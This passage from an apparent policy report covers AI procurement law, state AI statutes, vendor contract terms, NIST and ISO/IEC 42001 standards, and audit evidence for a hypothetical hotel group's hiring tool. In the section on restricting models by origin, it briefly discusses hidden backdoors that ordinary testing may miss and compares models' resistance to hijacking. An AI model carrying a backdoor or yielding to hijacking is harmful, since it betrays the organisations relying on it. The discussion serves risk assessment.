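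Government contractors have less freedom. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that they may not supply a product excluded by a FASCSA order, or use it to perform a contract the order covers. They also have to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review noted that the meaning of "use" is unsettled. If the hotel group has a contract to house federal staff and prepares the invoices with a DeepSeek model, it may be using the model to perform that contract.

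American vendors can face exclusion too, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advises contractors to keep separate records of where they use a vendor in Pentagon work, other federal work and commercial work. A company with these records can limit replacing a model to the work where it is required.

Other procurement rules apply to every vendor. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also told agencies to protect their ability to switch vendors.

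### State laws

Several state laws apply to the hotel group whatever model it uses. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants and staff, and has barred uses that have a discriminatory effect on them. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, compared with six months in the EU. The group should therefore copy any records it still needs before it closes an account with a vendor.

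Texas's AI law, also in force since 1 January 2026, bans systems built or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A California law that took effect the same day requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies need to check that each law still applies.

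States have also restricted DeepSeek on their own equipment. A 2025 Virginia order covered government devices and wireless networks (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). It did not cover a contractor running the weights on its own machines and network.

### Restricting models by origin or by behaviour

The House chairmen want broader restrictions. Smalley reported that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Neither these recommendations nor the No Adversarial AI Act is law. The Act would keep models from all countries designated as foreign adversaries out of federal IT systems, but it had not passed when its sponsor promoted it on 19 October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based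 DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A milder bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In the House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairmen argue that acting early is cheaper. They recall that a House committee warned in 2012 about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. This argument is serious because ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor.

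A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict the faults that tests can find. In Reflection AI's tests, the Chinese models resisted hijacking far better than gpt-oss-120b, so a rule based on origin could lead a contractor to choose the more vulnerable model.

The risk of data going to China also depends more on who hosts a model than on who developed it. The Korea Times reported that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in 2025 over data collection. If the hotel group runs the weights on its own server, data doesn't go to China unless the surrounding software sends it there.

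An origin rule would also have to define when a derivative such as Composer 2 stops counting as Chinese. A rule based on tests avoids this problem, but officials would have to choose the tests and repeat them for every new version.

Cooley recommends treating foreign origin as one factor to check before adopting a model, not as a reason to reject it outright. That seems sensible for a tool that runs on an isolated server and summarises calls. For software that controls a power station, even a small chance of sabotage may justify excluding developers whose government could order it. The power station would still need limits enforced outside the model, because an intruder could also plant a backdoor in an American model.

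A model's origin can raise other legal questions. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, so US rules restrict what companies may export to it. Downloading its weights is not an export to Z.ai, but sending the company controlled technology to get help with the model could be.

### What the contracts promise

A service contract can include promises about the future, whereas an open licence mostly permits use of what the developer has already published. The table compares Anthropic's standard commercial terms and policies, AWS's terms for hosting gpt-oss on Bedrock, and Apache 2.0, the licence for the gpt-oss weights. The indemnity terms for Anthropic and AWS date from 2025, and large customers may negotiate better ones.

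| Question | Anthropic | AWS hosting gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the other party train on the customer's data? | No | No | Developer receives no data |
| Who defends a copyright claim over the output? | Anthropic, with exceptions | Customer; AWS's indemnity covers Amazon's own models | Customer |
| How much notice comes before a model's retirement? | At least 60 days | At least six months | Never expires, but no promise of updates |
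| What can the customer audit? | Mainly independent auditors' reports | Mainly independent auditors' reports | The files themselves; no right to audit the developer |
| Who reports a data breach to the customer? | Anthropic | AWS | Nobody |

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of legal claims against someone else. Anthropic's covers intellectual property claims against paying customers, but not claims that arise from the customer's input or changes to the output. It would not cover a claim that the model ranked the hotel group's applicants unfairly. If the group hosted gpt-oss itself, it would have to pay for its own defence against both intellectual property and unfair ranking claims.

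Notice periods have exceptions too. Anthropic could not give 60 days' notice when the government ordered it to suspend Fable in June. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable, so it can't end the group's permission to use its copy as long as the group follows the licence. But the licence doesn't require OpenAI to tell the group about a flaw.

Other open licences have more conditions. Moonshot's licence for the original Kimi K2 requires a commercial product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A large hotel-booking service might have to display the name, but an internal hiring tool would not. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company therefore needs to check the licence for each new version, even within the same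 model family.

Cooley also warns about "copyleft" terms, which can require a company to publish derivatives under the same open terms. If the group fine-tunes a model with such terms on its own hiring records, it should check the license before sharing the fine-tuned model with a franchise partner.

A company can replace some missing contractual promises with its own procedures, such as following the developer's security announcements, and can buy others from a hosting provider. Neither can replace a large vendor's ability to pay for a lawsuit, so a small company may also want insurance, if it can find a policy that covers AI output.

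### Requirements that don't name a vendor

Laws and contracts differ between countries and vendors, but a company can organise its work around standards that don't depend on either. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, describes results rather than products, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One result is that a company monitors the pre-trained models it builds on as part of regular maintenance, and it decides how to do this for each model.

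Texas's law also gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI version of the framework or a similar recognised framework.

NIST's security control overlays for AI are more specific. NIST proposed them in August 2025 as adaptations of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. They cover generative AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive AI and AI development. One control in the catalogue, least privilege, gives each user or program only the access it needs. A company can apply it the same way to an agent running Claude and one running Qwen.

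ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit its own work and correct problems. The organisation must also have a process for checking that suppliers' products and services fit its approach. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against NIST's framework.

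### One requirement, two sets of evidence

Suppose an auditor asks the hotel group to show that it monitors the model behind its ranking tool, as NIST's framework recommends. The group could offer this evidence:

| What the auditor wants to know | Closed model | Self-hosted gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running? | Dated model name in the response logs | Hashes of the weight files, plus records of the compression and serving software |
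| Would the group notice a change? | Results of daily tests, and the vendor's notices | Approved change requests, and alerts if a file's hash changes |
| Does the model still rank fairly? | Latest test results, with the vendor's filters on | Results of the same tests, with the group's own filters on |
| Who watches for misuse? | Group's log reviews and any warnings from the vendor | Group's log reviews |
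| Who acts on a problem? | Named owner and records of past decisions | Named owner and records of past decisions |

The group can use the same fairness tests and pass marks for both models. The biggest difference, shown in the first row, is that the group can prove which weights it hosts but has to rely on the vendor's statement for the closed model. The self-hosted model requires more evidence from the group's own engineers.

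### What a certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a suitable management system within a stated scope, not that a particular model resists hijacking or ranks applicants fairly. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, 17 months before it released Fable 5. In later audits, auditors check that the management system still works, but they don't test the safety of each new model.

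A certificate's scope may also leave out the part that matters to a buyer. A host's certificate can cover how it runs gpt-oss without covering how OpenAI trained the model, and neither company's certificate covers the hotel group's ranking tool. Buyers can ask for the certificate's scope and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted from the standard and explains any it has left out.

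ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because the Act relies on separate European standards. Delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.
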